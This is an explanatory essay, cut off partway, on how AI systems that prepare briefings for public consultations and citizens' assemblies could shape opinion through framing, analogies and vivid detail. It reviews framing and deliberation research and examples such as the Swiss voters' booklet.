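# How AI narrators' analogies and vivid details shape public consultation

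## How AI narrators prepare citizens for consultations

In a public consultation, a public body asks citizens for their views before it decides. In a citizens' assembly, a group of citizens chosen by lot learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Both depend on a briefing, the information people receive before they give a view, deliberate or vote. Civil servants, experts and campaigners have usually written these briefings. Some governments and civic groups now give part of that work to an AI narrator, an AI system that turns source documents into an explanation for citizens, as text, audio, video or conversation.

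A person or AI system explaining a document has to choose which comparison to use, which detail to make vivid, and which consequence to put first. The document does not settle these choices, and they may affect what people remember from a briefing and what they later argue.

### Where the briefing comes in

A consultation usually starts when a public body chooses a question and publishes material about it. People respond through a survey, a letter, a meeting or a website, and staff read and sort the replies. The body is not bound by the replies and may revise its plan or leave it alone, but it should then report what it did with them.

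*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 OECD study, describes how Cambridge, in England, consulted residents twice in 2024 on a design code, a set of guidelines for how its northern neighbourhoods should develop. Residents first filled in an online survey and pinned comments to a map. The city drafted five design principles from their responses, and residents then commented on the draft. An AI tool helped to analyse the comments, and the council's consultation team estimated that it cut the time needed for this work by about half.

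An assembly involves far fewer people and requires much more of them. Organisers plan the agenda and recruit members by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. Members learn from written material and speakers, deliberate in small groups with a facilitator, and decide on their recommendations by vote or consensus. The organisers then take the results to the authorities and the wider public. In Deschutes County, Oregon, the civil society organisation Healthy Democracy wrote to 12,500 residents in late 2024 and selected 30 of them. Over two weekends, these members produced 23 recommendations on youth homelessness.

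In a consultation, people receive the briefing after the question and before they reply. In an assembly, it fills the learning phase, and members may return to it while they deliberate. Because the briefing comes first, any slant in it may already have influenced the replies, and officials cannot detect that influence from the replies alone. If software miscounts the replies to a consultation, however, an official can recount them.

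### A human-written model: the Swiss voters' booklet

Switzerland has sent voters an official booklet before national votes since 1977. Unlike a consultation, a vote binds the government, but the booklet serves the same purpose as any other briefing, and its production is unusually well documented.

The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976) requires the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, to provide a "short, objective explanation" with each proposal and to take account of the opinions of significant minorities. The committee behind a popular initiative or a referendum supplies its own arguments, which the cabinet may change or reject only if they are defamatory, blatantly false or too long. Voters must have their ballot papers three to four weeks before polling day, and the explanation must be online at least six weeks before. Whenever the cabinet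 informs voters about a proposal, the act also requires it to be complete, objective, transparent and proportionate.

Work on a booklet begins six months ahead, according to Swissinfo's *Direct democracy also has its user guide*. The responsible ministry drafts the texts. Government representatives and communication specialists from the ministries, the chancellery and the translation departments review them at three meetings, where some participants play ordinary citizens and question the experts. Staff check every figure and graph twice. The minister can request wording changes, and the whole cabinet approves the final version. At the time of the article, the print run was 5.4 million copies, at 9.4 centimes each.

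Mistakes still get through. In 2011 federal judges called the booklet on a corporate tax reform "incomplete" and "incorrect", and in 2014 the French edition contained a mistranslation of an initiative's text.

The booklet's contents follow a fixed order. *Gestaltungskonzept Erläuterungen des Bundesrates*, a design note from the Bundeskanzlei (Federal Chancellery), describes a layout with a quick overview followed by the details. The Bundeskanzlei's booklet for the vote of 14 June 2026, *Erläuterungen des Bundesrates* (2026), gives each proposal a two-page summary, then a detailed account, the arguments of both sides, and finally the legal text.

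One proposal in that booklet was an initiative to keep the Swiss population below 10 million until 2050. Both sides start from the same figure, about 9.1 million residents at the end of 2025, but describe the growth differently. The initiative committee writes that the population grew by a million in 12 years, mainly because of "massive" immigration, and then describes vanishing meadows, overcrowded trains and knife attacks. The government writes that the population has grown by 1.7 million since 2002, when free movement with the European Union began. It attributes 80 percent of that growth to immigration, which it says depends mostly on the labour market. It warns that under the initiative, hospitals and nursing homes could no longer care for old and sick people as they do now.

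A line on the committee's pages says that the committee is responsible for their content and wording, so readers know who chose the images of meadows and trains. The opening summary has no such line, although the whole booklet is published under the cabinet's name. The summary's background paragraph already mentions hospitals and nursing homes that recruit in the EU, a point the government later uses in its argument. Six months of checking by several departments did not remove all emphasis from the text, and probably no procedure could. The Swiss procedure does give both sides space and every voter the same text.

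### What AI does at this step

The OECD study is the widest survey of actual practice. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries, collected through desk research and sorted by the task the AI performs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a summary of the study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives the counts. Fifteen cases are "sense-making" tools, which mostly group and summarise what citizens have sent in. Nine are chatbots and similar assistants, eight are translation tools and four help to run discussions. Simulation, moderation, transcription and the design of whole platforms have three cases each. Tools that produce or adapt information are the smallest category, with two cases.

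On a strict count, two of the 50 cases concern informing citizens. Adding the chatbots brings the number to 11, still fewer than the 15 on the analysing side. These categories are imprecise. Clara, a chatbot on Madrid's participation platform, explains how to take part rather than what is at stake in a proposal. The OECD discusses MAPLE under sense-making, although this non-profit gives the public AI summaries of draft laws in Massachusetts, where more than 6,000 bills are filed in an average year. The OECD also warns that its findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. The figures describe where a sample of organisers used AI tools and do not measure how many citizens have read an AI briefing.

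Cost probably explains much of the imbalance. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. Savings on that work are easy to see, while a better briefing saves officials much less and has benefits that are harder to measure.

Still, several kinds of AI narrator are in use, and all of the following are open to the public. Swindon Borough Council, in England, built a tool called Simply Readable that rewrites technical documents in Easy Read, a simplified format for people with learning disabilities. It handles council documents in general. Brazil's federal participation platform has an AI avatar that translates the site's text into sign language. In 2024, France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council introduced a search tool for the records of a citizens' convention on end-of-life care, after the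 convention had finished. Users type a question in ordinary language, and the tool points them to the videos and written records.

A chatbot built at the University of Wuppertal comes closer to a full briefing. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes its use in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia, where an assembly considered how to foster local democratic participation. The project team filled a database with the information that experts had given the assembly, and members could question the chatbot whenever they liked during the learning phase and deliberation. Blank calls it the first German assembly whose members could use an AI system designed for the purpose. Members of the public did use this chatbot, though only the few in the assembly. The researchers observed the proceedings, surveyed members before, during and after, and held interviews to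 find out how members reacted and whether the chatbot affected their deliberation.

Audio is further from civic use. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) built a bot called Audry that turns an uploaded document into a podcast or news briefing, as commercial tools such as Google's NotebookLM do. The DVLA had neurodiverse people and people whose first language is not English in mind. Audry is an internal tool for authorised staff, and no consultation has used it. The public can hear one sample, an audio version of the agency's blog post about the project.

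Audry uses several AI personas to make a script. One checks grammar and British cultural references, and another checks that the content complies with government standards. An "Expressive Delivery Advisor", which the developers compare to a drama teacher, suggests pauses, changes of tone and emotional cues. An editor persona then rewrites the script on the advice of the other three. The agency lists no persona that compares the script with the source document. That may be good enough for a staff podcast, but in a consultation it would mean that one reviewer works on the briefing's emotional delivery and none checks whether it is balanced.

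AI projects in public consultation are often small and temporary. Most organisers the OECD studied set up a tool for a single process, and local governments lead in using such tools. Three national prototypes, from the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain, were still in testing when the OECD wrote. Direct evidence about AI briefings in real consultations is therefore scarce, and most of what researchers know about framing comes from studies of people reading human-written text.

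### One fact, four wordings

In 2023 Helsinki used an AI image tool, UrbanistAI, to discuss with residents and local entrepreneurs what to do with three streets in the city centre that would be free of cars in the summer months. An AI narrator could put that fact in any of these ways (the wordings are invented):

- Bare number: "Three streets in the city centre will be closed to cars in the summer months."
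- Analogy: "Closing the three streets for the summer is like pushing back the furniture before a party: the room stays the same, but people can move."
- Vivid scene: "On a warm July evening, children draw in chalk where cars stood in May, and a café owner carries two more tables out into the road."
- Emphasis on a cost: "Drivers who use three streets in the city centre will have to find another way round in the summer months."

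None of the four versions contradicts the plan, but each gives readers different material to argue with. The party analogy suggests that cars are clutter and that everything goes back afterwards. A narrator could equally have compared the closure to a blocked artery, which would have made readers think about where the traffic goes. The scene includes a café owner and children whom no planning document mentions, so the narrator must either find such details in the evidence or invent them. The last version adds only the driver's point of view. Neutrality is even harder with image tools, because a picture of a street has to show some weather and some passers-by.

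Researchers use the term "framing effect" for a change in judgment that comes from how someone presents an issue. An equivalence frame is one of two wordings that state the same fact, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". If Helsinki's summer lasts three months, "closed to cars for three months a year" and "open to cars for nine" are also equivalent. An emphasis frame stresses some true considerations over others, as the driver's version does. Emphasis frames are more common in civic material and harder to judge, because the two versions contain different information and a reader may be right to respond to the difference.

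An analogy explains one thing by showing how it is like another, and a metaphor compares two things by describing one as the other ("the street is the city's living room"). A vivid detail is something concrete, sensory or personal that is easy to picture. In practice these overlap with emphasis, since the chalk drawings also stress a benefit.

Experiments on briefings measure at least two separate things: recall, which is what people can report from a briefing without looking at it again, and opinion, which is what they think of the proposal. Someone might remember a vivid detail, such as a café table, without changing their opinion, or change their opinion because of it and later forget it.

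To compare results across experiments, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If readers of the vivid version recall 12 points out of 20 on average, readers of the bare version recall 11, and the standard deviation is 5, then d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. A gap of 2.5 points would give a d of 0.5, or medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random reader of the vivid version recalls more than a random reader of the bare one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A d of 0.5 raises this to about 64%. A small effect can't be detected in any one person, but it could matter in a close vote if every voter had the same briefing.

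People disagree about how much an AI narrator's choices matter. Some hold that framing steers what citizens think, so whoever picks the comparison can change the outcome even when every fact is correct. Others answer that facts and open debate matter more than framing, because citizens also hear the opposing case and respond to its substance. Still others argue that vivid explanations help, because people understand and remember a good comparison or a concrete scene but would forget a bare number.

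## The case that framing steers what citizens think

People who believe that framing steers opinion usually begin with an experiment called the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths.

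| Wording | Certain programme | Share choosing it | Gamble | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Yet support for the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower when the students read about deaths.

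Tversky and Kahneman, both psychologists, explain this with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The square root is a simple stand-in for that pattern:

- Lives saved: 200 certain lives are worth √200, or about 14.1. A one-third chance of 600 is worth √600 / 3, or about 8.2. The certain programme looks better.
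- Deaths: 400 certain deaths count as −√400, or −20. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −2√600 / 3, or about −16.3. The gamble looks less bad.

The word "saved" makes readers compare the outcome with everyone dying, while "die" makes them compare it with everyone living. Neither comparison is a factual error, so checking the briefing against its source would not reveal a problem.

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They also describe a dispute over whether shops could charge more for credit card payments. Card industry representatives asked that any price difference be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge", because customers mind paying a surcharge more than they mind missing a discount. A council planning a peak-hour road toll could likewise describe the lower price as an off-peak discount.

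People are usually unaware of the other wording, and would want their preferences not to depend on it. In a problem about money, 73% of respondents chose a combination of two options that was plainly worse than another available combination. When the researchers added up each combination and showed the totals to a new group, all 86 people chose the better one. The disease problem has no such totals, and someone who sees both wordings may still not know which answer to give up.

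The disease problem offers a certain outcome and a gamble with every probability stated, but most consultations, such as one about a new bus lane, offer neither. Some readers may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the two wordings not quite equivalent. The experiment shows that a true description can reverse a choice, but not how often that happens when people read about local policy.

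### What a briefing selects and leaves out

Most civic framing works through emphasis. Many researchers use the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

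According to Entman, a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Suppose a council proposes to replace a row of parking spaces with trees, and two briefings list the same facts after different openings. One opens with last summer's heat, which makes heat the problem, bare asphalt the cause and trees the natural remedy. The other opens with a plumber who can't park near her customers, which makes access the problem and the trees its cause.

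Omission matters as much as emphasis. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news reports covered a real dispute over whether to go to war soon or try sanctions first, with war likely later. Political leaders on both sides tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so that option was largely missing from the news. A report could balance the two positions and still leave out negotiation. A consultation briefing can have the same fault if it carefully compares two plans for a site but never mentions a third.

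Entman also cites survey research in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He doesn't think frames work on everyone. Someone with strong views on civil liberties might reject mandatory testing however the question was worded, because what stands out to readers depends on what they already believe as well as on the text.

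In *Generative metaphor*, an essay first published in 1979, the philosopher and planning scholar Donald Schön (1993) treats metaphor as part of how people "set the problems we later try to solve". His main example is slum housing, which *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an encyclopedia entry from the Union of International Associations (UIA), sets out in detail. If planners see a slum as a blight or a disease, removing it seems the obvious response even before they compare policies. If they see it as a natural community, they are more inclined to support the life already there.

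Schön thought more facts would not settle such a conflict, because each side has already picked its facts through its own metaphor. A briefing on the slum could report the same rents and number of damp flats under either description, but one reader would take the damp as a reason to demolish the buildings and another as a reason to repair them. People are often unaware of the metaphor they are using, and Schön compared its hold on them to a spell that they could break by stating the metaphor explicitly and asking where it doesn't fit. He argued from cases, but later experiments measured how far a single metaphor in a text moves its readers.

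### How a frame can change an opinion without changing a belief

Older theories of persuasion look at changes in belief. A campaigner tells people that trees cool a street, they come to believe it, and their opinion of the plan improves. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997), in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, argue that framing works differently, and the results of their experiment support them. A frame can leave people's beliefs alone and change how much each belief counts. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman used the same model in *Framing Theory* (2007). It treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

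A = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

Here A is a person's overall attitude to the proposal. Each v is the value of one consideration, positive if it supports the proposal and negative if it counts against it. Each w is the weight the person gives that consideration, and the weights add up to 1.

Take a resident who is thinking about the trees. To her the lost parking is worth −3 and the shade +2. If she weighs them equally, she narrowly opposes the plan:

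0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (+2) = −0.5

Then she reads a briefing that dwells on hot afternoons. She still dislikes losing the parking exactly as much as before, and likes the shade no more, but shade now takes up more of her thinking:

0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × (+2) = +0.5

She has moved from opposition to support, although none of her beliefs has changed. She switches when shade has a weight of 0.6, where the two sides cancel out. If the weights stayed equal, a campaigner would have to persuade her to double the value she places on shade, from +2 to +4, to get the same result.

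The model also explains why framing doesn't change some people's minds. A neighbour who depends on his van might value the parking at −8. With the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7, his score is −1, so he still opposes the plan, and he would support it only if his weight on shade were above 0.8. Framing should therefore most affect people who have reasons on both sides and no strong preference between them. Many people are probably in that position when they start a consultation on an unfamiliar local question.

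*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) comes closer to what a narrator does. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Viewers of the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. Most people value both free speech and public order, so the stories only had to emphasize one of these values rather than teach a new one.

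Chong and Druckman describe three conditions a consideration must meet before it affects an opinion, and a frame can act on each.

- **Availability.** The consideration must be somewhere in the person's memory. A resident who has never heard that trees cool a street can't take it into account.
- **Accessibility.** It must come to mind when she forms her opinion. She may know about the cooling and still think only of parking, in which case shade has a weight of zero and her score is −3. A recent or repeated mention makes it more likely that she will think of it.
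- **Applicability.** She must judge it relevant and strong enough to count. If the trees are going on the shaded north side of a tall building, she may think of the cooling and dismiss it.

A frame can make a consideration come to mind more easily without the reader noticing, while judging whether it applies usually takes some conscious thought. This is one reason people who think framing steers opinion worry about hurried or uninterested readers, who may use whatever comes to mind without making that judgment.

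Memory research offers some support for the accessibility step. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues review query theory, which traces framing effects to attention and memory. According to the theory, people work out what they prefer by asking themselves a series of questions, and the reasons they recall first tend to crowd out later ones. If so, a briefing that mentions shade before parking could favour the trees even if it gives both the same number of words.

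The model simplifies real opinions. Nobody can observe a weight directly, and a final score of +0.5 could mean either that shade gained weight or that the resident came to value it more. When a briefing makes a new consideration available, the reader also learns something, so a belief has changed too. To tell these routes apart, researchers have to ask people what they believe and how important each point is to them, as well as whether they support the plan.

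### How large the effects are

Single experiments can mislead, and earlier framing studies had reached mixed conclusions. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The size of the effect depended on what the experimenters measured:

- Political attitudes: a medium-sized effect.
- Emotions: also medium-sized.
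- Behaviour: negligible.

A medium effect would be large enough to decide many votes. Suppose opinion on a proposal follows a bell curve and splits evenly, and two frames shift opinion equally far in opposite directions. A Cohen's d of 0.5 between the two groups would mean about 60% support under one frame and 40% under the other. With a d of 0.2, the figures would be about 54% and 46%.

Entman discusses an issue with three possible frames that produce 40%, 50% and 60% approval, and asks which figure an official should treat as the public's real view. The official can't simply take the highest, and choosing among them would require everyone to agree first on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete. An official reading replies to a consultation has a harder task, because residents have normally seen only one version of the briefing and the official never learns how they would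 have answered the others.

The negligible effect on behaviour seriously limits the steering view. It suggests that people may answer a survey differently after reading a frame but then act much as they would have anyway. This limit matters less for written consultations, where a reply is mostly a statement of attitude and the medium effect is probably the better guide to what people write. Attending a meeting or voting is behaviour, and the evidence that framing steers it is much weaker.

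Amsalem and Zoizner also found only small effects in more realistic experiments where people met competing frames. They conclude that political elites can influence citizens through framing, but only to a limited extent, and that citizens seem more competent than some scholars think. In a review of research on the framing of language, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly call framing powerful but say its effects "are not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

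There is good evidence that a frame can noticeably shift the opinions people report when they see it without competing frames. This supports a modest version of the steering view, but the evidence concerns messages written by people, not AI briefings.

### Why AI could make framing matter more

People who hold the steering view give several reasons to worry more about an AI narrator than about a civil servant with the same brief. These are arguments that need to be tested against evidence about AI text and real consultations.

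An AI narrator's framing could steer opinion partly because so many residents may hear the same one. Residents who hear about the trees from a council leaflet, a local paper and an angry shopkeeper get three different emphases, but they may get only one if they all ask the same AI narrator. The Swiss voters' booklet also reaches everybody, but it includes both sides' arguments and goes through months of review, whereas a small council could publish an AI briefing in an afternoon.

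The same model may also serve many councils at once. If a hundred councils each employ a different writer, and the writers' slants are unrelated, most of the slant cancels out and the average is only about a tenth the size of a typical writer's. If all hundred use one model with a consistent slant, the average is as large as the model's own. This argument depends on models having a consistent slant, which researchers can measure.

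Another reason is that AI narrators write smooth, confident prose, and readers may treat good writing as a sign of good information. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Lost Before Translation*. They passed texts through chains of 100 AI relays, each instructed to share the important parts with the next, and gave people either the original or the final version. Readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished but remembered the facts less well. A real briefing would go through far fewer steps, so the experiment probably exaggerates these effects.

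Finally, listeners may take an AI narrator to be neutral. They can discount what a campaigner tells them because they know the campaigner wants something, but an AI system has no obvious stake in a row of parking spaces. Entman similarly argued that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. In the relay experiments, however, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that readers saw less balance in the relayed texts but rated them as more credible. People may therefore notice that a briefing is one-sided and trust it anyway.

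## The case that facts and open debate outweigh framing

In most framing experiments, each participant sees one version of an issue and gives an opinion straight afterwards. Few citizens encounter a public dispute this way. A resident who reads that new trees will cool her street may also hear from a neighbour who is about to lose his parking space, and she knows the street herself. People who doubt that framing has much influence on opinion attribute the large effects to participants seeing only one frame, and expect those effects to shrink once citizens hear a rival frame, talk to one another and draw on their own values.

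### Hearing both frames

The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault made this objection in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), complaining that framing researchers had studied citizens who were "artificially sequestered" with one way of thinking about an issue. One of their survey experiments asked people whether they would let a group with extreme views hold a rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it stressed the risk of violence. This 40-point gap is nearly as large as the one in the disease problem.

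Sniderman and Theriault also gave some people both considerations in the same question. These people answered more in line with their own values than people who had heard only one side. A similar experiment on government spending for the poor, which set the chance to get ahead against higher taxes, had the same result.

If an attitude is a weighted sum, the arithmetic shows why a second frame might do this. The resident values the lost parking at −3 and the shade at +2, while a retired man across the road values them at −2 and +4. A briefing that gives shade 70% of the weight makes both of them support the trees, with scores of +0.5 and +2.2. A briefing that gives parking 70% makes both oppose them, at −1.5 and −0.2. If they read both briefings and end up weighing the two points equally, she scores −0.5 and he scores +1, so they disagree because they value the parking and the shade differently.

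In that example the two frames are equally good, which is rare in politics. Chong and Druckman tested uneven contests in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Adults and students gave their opinions on a plan to manage urban growth or on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Chong and Druckman varied which frames people read, how many, how often each appeared and how strong each was. They had measured strength beforehand by asking other people how effective each argument was.

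The strong frame in favour of the growth plan was that it would preserve open space, and the strong frame against it was that it would make housing more expensive. The weak frame in favour was that denser building would create closer communities. The weak frame against was that ordinary voters were not competent to take part in planning decisions.

| What people read | What happened to their opinions |
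|---|---|
| One strong frame | They moved towards that side |
| One weak frame | They hardly moved |
| Two strong frames on opposite sides | The effects roughly cancelled out |
| A strong frame and a weak one on opposite sides | The strong frame won, even when the weak one appeared more often |

In these experiments, repetition did not beat quality, and people seemed to judge arguments on their merits. This is good evidence that substance matters. If repetition could beat quality, the side with the larger advertising budget would usually win.

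Still, the results don't fully support this view. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition alters the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it, since a strong frame still moves people when its rival is weak. A frame counts as strong only because people find it persuasive. In *Framing Theory*, they warn that a strong frame may rest on exaggeration or lies, so the frame that prevails isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

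A weak frame could even backfire when set against a strong one, pushing some people further towards the strong side. Suppose a narrator explains at length how trees cool a street and then adds that some residents "may be unfamiliar with the new layout". The briefing would pass a quick check for balance because it has a point on each side, but the weak objection may raise support for the trees more than having no objection would.

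Party loyalty can also make people less responsive to good arguments. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, 2013) reports two survey experiments, on oil drilling and immigration. Participants who were told that the parties were polarised relied more on party endorsements and less on the substance of the arguments, and felt more confident in their opinions. Many local consultations have no clear party line, so arguments may count for more there than in national politics, but residents also have one less cue to weigh against the briefing.

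### Talking to people who read something else

Much of what citizens hear about a proposal comes from other citizens. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson examined this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), with an experiment on US campaign finance reform. Some participants read an article that presented limits on political money as a threat to free speech, and others read one that presented the limits as a check on special interests. Participants then gave their opinions without discussion, after talking with people who had read the same article, or after talking in a group that mixed readers of the two articles.

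The article influenced opinion in the expected direction among participants who didn't discuss it. The effect remained when people talked with others who had read the same article, but conversation in the mixed groups eliminated it. When the researchers questioned participants again about ten days later, the effect had faded even among those who hadn't discussed the issue.

A year later, in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman extended the test to equivalence frames, using the disease problem and three similar ones. Some participants solved the problems alone after reading one wording, as in Tversky and Kahneman's original study. Others also read a counter-frame that restated the options in the opposite wording, so someone who had read that 200 people would be saved also read that 400 would die. Still others discussed the problems in groups whose members had read either the same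 wording or different ones.

Counter-frames and mixed groups greatly reduced the framing effects and sometimes removed them. Participants with relevant expertise were also harder to influence. This result is more impressive than the one on campaign finance because the disease problem is the classic demonstration that people contradict themselves, and a few sentences from the other side were often enough to prevent the contradiction.

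A much larger experiment suggests that people in ordinary civic discussions respond to argument. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes how Kevin Esterling and colleagues randomly assigned 2,793 Americans to discussion tables of about eight people in 19 town halls. The arguments at a table changed people's opinions, and the tables did not simply polarise along ideological lines. Opinions were most likely to change when participants thought the discussion was well informed. However, Esterling's team did not try to separate the effect of the information from that of the discussion, a distinction that matters when a narrator supplies the information.

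### Opinions that move before the discussion

The clearest attempt to separate the two comes from a citizens' jury, which works like a small citizens' assembly and usually has 12 to 25 members. A jury normally starts with an information phase, in which witnesses present evidence and jurors question them. Jurors then have time to reflect before the deliberation phase, in which they weigh the options and try to reach a common view.

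The jury met in Australia to consider the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road in the far northeast between Cape Tribulation and the Bloomfield River. Its organisers tried to follow the ideals of deliberative democracy as closely as they could, according to *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (2005), a report on the project. Twelve jurors filled in surveys at the start, between the information and deliberation phases, and at the end.

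Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer analysed the results in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003). The jurors' opinions of the policy options changed a great deal, and "by a wide margin" the larger change came during the information phase, before formal discussion began. Goodin and Niemeyer describe this phase as full of "deliberation within", in which people imagine what others would say and argue the matter out in their own heads, rather than simply absorbing what they hear.

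Twelve people are too few to settle much, but Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in Scotland. They ran three juries at about the same time: one in an area with a wind farm, one in an area with a planned wind farm, and one in an area with neither. Each jury had to propose key principles for deciding about wind farms. Jurors gave their opinions on climate change, wind energy and wind farms at the start and after each phase (information, reflection and deliberation).

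In all three juries, the information phase changed opinions most. Jurors kept changing their minds in the later phases, and the size and direction of the changes depended on who was on the jury. The same evidence therefore didn't lead everyone to the same conclusion, which supports the idea that citizens judge information by what they already know and value.

These juries do not show that discussion hardly matters. The information phase always came first, when jurors had the most to learn and the fewest settled opinions, so the later phases had less left to change. Jurors also questioned witnesses and talked informally with each other during the information phase.

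*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues, reports an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that used a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens is briefed, discusses the issues and questions experts. Half the participants discussed the expansion of the local airport first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The other half took the issues in the opposite order, so at the midpoint each half had discussed an issue that the other had not. Discussion only slightly changed opinions about the airport, which people already knew well, but had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few had thought about.

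Discussion can change people's opinions after a briefing, especially on unfamiliar subjects. But the New Haven organisers had tried to make their briefing balanced, and the Australian and Scottish juries heard witnesses with different positions. The juries' early changes of opinion came from hearing competing accounts, the kind of exposure Sniderman and Theriault favoured.

If a single AI narrator supplies the information instead, the same finding is evidence against the view that open debate outweighs framing. The phase in which opinions move most would then depend on one narrator's choice of comparison and emphasis. Jurors could still weigh the arguments privately, but only with the considerations the narrator had given them and whatever they already knew. Many of them might have moved in the same direction before they began to talk.

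Niemeyer later gave a partial answer to this worry in *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (2011), which re-examines the Bloomfield jury along with another Australian case. He argues that manipulation or too much attention to symbolic issues had distorted people's opinions before they arrived, and that deliberation brought their preferences closer to their underlying values. If he is right, a well-run assembly can undo a slant that citizens bring with them. It is less clear that an assembly can undo a slant in its own evidence, because in his cases the evidence helped correct the distortion.

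### When everyone has the same briefing

Rival frames can correct a slanted briefing only if someone in the room has heard one. If half of a town's residents hear one version of a proposal, half hear another, and they then talk in random groups of four, only about one group in eight will consist entirely of people who heard the same version. If 90% have used the same AI narrator and the rest have heard a rival version, about 66% of the groups will include nobody who heard the rival version. With groups of eight, the figure falls to about 43%. If everyone has the same briefing, every group is like the same-article groups in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, where conversation did not reduce the framing effect.

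This calculation is too pessimistic for familiar local questions. Everyone on a street knows about parking, and a van driver can raise it even if the briefing leaves it out. People with direct experience supply rival frames. But few residents have any experience of storing carbon dioxide under the seabed, so the first comparison they hear, perhaps with a fizzy drink under pressure or an old gas field being refilled, may be the only one they have.

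Somebody also has to express the rival frame well. A member who half remembers an objection from a newspaper may offer a weak version of it, and Chong and Druckman's results suggest that a weak version could do little good or even some harm. Meanwhile, the other members can repeat the narrator's polished case from memory.

The timing of the rival frame matters too. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages no longer balanced each other when they reached people days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the most recent message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A campaign leaflet that arrives just before the deadline might therefore outweigh an AI briefing from the month before, largely regardless of which is more accurate. But people who had processed the first message carefully tended to stick to it. Members of a citizens'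 assembly are there to study their material carefully, so a late correction may work least well on them.

Organisers could ask an AI system to supply the missing frame during the discussion. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment at Delft University of Technology that tested a version of this idea with 16 master's students in four groups. The students discussed two Dutch climate policies in an online chatroom. One would require homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other would expand offshore wind power in the North Sea. In each of a session's five rounds, the students talked for two and a half minutes, and then an AI system posted a message.

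Every group tried two systems, discussing a different policy with each. One system compared the conversation with profiles of Dutch citizens drawn from a survey of more than 12,000 people, chose a type of person whom nobody in the group had represented, and raised objections from that perspective with supporting evidence. The other summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise.

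When the system raised missing views, fewer students moved further toward the side their group already favored. The consensus-seeking system risked strengthening that lean. Xia and colleagues' main explanation is that a group leaning one way produces more arguments for that side, and its members then find the side more convincing. The study had only sixteen students, a very small sample, and relied on their own reports of their attitudes and experiences.

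The two systems did not differ significantly in how many students moved against their group's initial lean. The missing views seem to have done more to help students keep their positions than to move anyone back. That might be enough if the group began with opinions of its own. If a slanted briefing had already produced the lean, a system like this could keep the group from drifting further but leave most of the slant in place.

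The Delft students and the jurors in Queensland and Scotland did not receive slanted briefings. Druckman and Nelson gave whole groups the same one-sided article, but people had written it and each group talked only once. None of these experiments tested whether discussion among citizens corrects a slanted AI briefing. The hope that open debate would do so therefore rests on studies in which someone made sure the other side was present.

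## The case for vivid explanation and what it does to memory

Supporters of vivid explanation doubt that citizens have taken in the briefing, which people who fear framing and people who trust open debate both tend to assume. Many people never finish an official document, or have forgotten it by the time they speak, and a concrete scene or a good comparison may give them something to think with.

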